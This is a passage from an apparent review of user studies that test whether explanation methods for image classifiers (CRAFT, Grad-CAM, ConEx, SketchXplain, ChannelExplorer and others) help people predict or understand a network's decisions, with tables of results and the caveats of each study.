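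In the first of three tasks, a GoogLeNet distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose this task because a leaf's overall shape didn't reveal its family. In the third, a ResNet50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, two ImageNet classes it often confused. In the first and third tasks, half of the photographs were ones the classifier got wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help predict its answers.

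Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on CRAFT and ACE, the two methods that discover concepts automatically. The first row of the table gives the average accuracy of people who saw no explanations, and the other rows give usefulness scores. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the photograph.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
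| None (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT's score means that people predicted the classifier's output correctly 94.5% of the time. A perfect score would have been 1.62, so CRAFT had little room to improve. Grad-CAM also helped a great deal, and people who used it were correct 82.5% of the time. CRAFT did slightly better than Grad-CAM even when it showed only the concepts for each class, and better still when it added heatmaps of where each concept appeared.

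CRAFT's lead on leaves is too small to mean much. People averaged 86.1% with CRAFT and 85.0% with SmoothGrad. With about 30 people per group and 21 questions each, that is about seven answers out of 630. The heatmap scores also came from the 2021 study, so participants were not randomly assigned to heatmaps or CRAFT. The lack of random assignment could easily explain the difference on leaves, though it matters little for the much larger difference on huskies.

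The ranking of the heatmaps changed with the task. Grad-CAM was the best heatmap for the huskies but only average for the leaves. The input gradient barely helped with the huskies but was among the best for the leaves. Grad-CAM's coarse patches are enough to show that a network relies on snow, but the leaf classifier may have used veins or the edge of the leaf, which a finer map shows better.

### Why the foxes defeated every method

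On the foxes, no method beat the group without explanations. Colin and colleagues looked for the reason in three properties of the heatmaps.

Faithfulness, measured with the usual pixel-removal test, didn't explain why heatmaps failed to help with the foxes. The fox heatmaps were about as faithful as those for the other tasks, and across the tasks where heatmaps helped, more faithful ones were if anything slightly less useful. Complexity, estimated from how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG file, didn't explain the failure either.

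The best predictor of how much the heatmaps helped was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike, and those for the two foxes were very similar. This makes sense because a heatmap that highlights snow in one photograph and grass in another almost reveals the rule, but one that highlights the ears of both foxes doesn't show whether the network uses their size, shape or colour. The correlation is based on only three tasks, though, which differed in many other ways.

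Colin and colleagues concluded that people need to know what the network detects as well as where. CRAFT provides this information, but people who used it predicted the fox classifier's output correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that not knowing what the network detects isn't the whole problem.

Its concepts may have been too broad. A concept such as "fox ear" could hide the distinction that matters, like the merged "dog" group in the invented layer. Or the network's mistakes may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both projects, considers a further remedy, training networks to reason more like people.

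CRAFT's results also show that a concept people can recognise isn't necessarily useful to them. People could usually find the intruder among image crops from its concepts, but concepts of the same kind did not help in the fox task.

### Recognising concepts and sketches

The user study for ConEx, which combines named concepts with a heatmap, tested whether people could recognize highlighted concepts. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people photographs with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the best match from five concepts of the same class, each illustrated with ten examples. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The study compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, another method that discovers concepts.

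| Measure | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Recognisable concepts | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx did best on every measure, so people could tell its concepts apart and describe them fairly consistently. This is partly because ConEx starts from attributes that a language model has put into words. Even the measures of recognition ranked the other two methods differently. MCD had more recognisable concepts than ACE, though the difference was not significant, but people matched far fewer of MCD's concepts correctly.

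Participants didn't have to predict the classifier's answer or judge whether it was right. ACE's concepts were reasonably easy to match in this study, but in the usefulness test they helped people much less than Grad-CAM did with the huskies and lowered their accuracy on the foxes.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a drawing. The system predicts a person's facial expression from named movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow. It uses Grad-CAM to locate these movements and draws the important ones in 24 strokes. In interviews, 19 people generally found heatmaps shown without the photograph unhelpful, but they could use the sketches to point out features they struggled to describe, such as wrinkles or the shape of a mouth.

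A timed study with 176 people tested how fast they could read each display. Participants saw an image for as little as a thirtieth of a second and then chose one of six expressions. When the image appeared that briefly, their answers matched the classifier's prediction more often with the sketch or a simple outline of the face than with the photograph itself. With more time, the photograph worked best. Heatmaps alone did worst throughout, as one would expect, since a heatmap without the photograph shows only a few coloured blobs.

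Agreement with the classifier is a weak test of this system, because the drawing process adjusts the strokes towards the predicted label. If the classifier mistook an angry face for a happy one, the sketch would probably look happier than the photograph and might make the mistake more convincing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well the sketches communicate, not whether people could predict the classifier's answers. They also didn't measure whether people could find its errors.

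For skin lesions, which are less familiar than faces, the researchers overlaid the sketches on the photographs. Ten people without clinical training said the lines drew their attention to signs of melanoma such as an irregular border. One of them found the sketches slower to understand than a plain outline.

### Letting people explore

The displays that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2018 depend on interaction, so the obvious test is to let people explore a network's hidden layers and then measure how well they predict its answers. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have run a test like this.

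Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested interactive explanations in *Interactivity x Explainability*, but did not include a real network's hidden layers. They gave 24 people mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations for bird identification. Each type came in a fixed version and three interactive ones, which let people hide less important parts with a slider, point at a part of the explanation to see its name or location, or change the bird's features and watch the explanation and prediction change.

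People liked the labels that appeared on hover more than either the fixed version or the editable birds. Half found editing overwhelming because six features with two options each give 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change several things at once. In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, participants changed one feature at a time and undid each change before trying the next. Editing also helped six people correct a misunderstanding of the fixed concept display. But ratings of how well people understood the model didn't differ significantly between the versions, and the study didn't test whether people could predict the model's answers.

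Nine graduate students used *ChannelExplorer* (2025) to examine the hidden layers of InceptionV3, a later version of GoogLeNet, and look for the source of confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of shark. Their answers were spread over much of the second half of the network. They also picked out channels that seemed to cause errors, but when the researchers removed all of these channels, the network performed exactly as before. The network did not need the channels, but if they had caused the errors, removing them should have improved its accuracy. According to the paper, the tool can only narrow a fault down to a range of places.

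Other interactive studies had different goals. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked a classifier's concepts as spurious in six sessions so that the researchers could remove them. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025) let people steer a network's training through an interactive plot of its hidden activity. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 people explore the features of sparse autoencoders for language models, not image classifiers.

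One reason for the shortage may be the time such studies take. When Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to describe two features of a sparse autoencoder and predict their responses to new images, the task took 25 minutes on average, even after the researchers had reduced the scoring scale to low, medium and high. At that rate, one person would need 1,600 hours to work through a dictionary of 7,680 features, the size used for most of the vision transformers described earlier.
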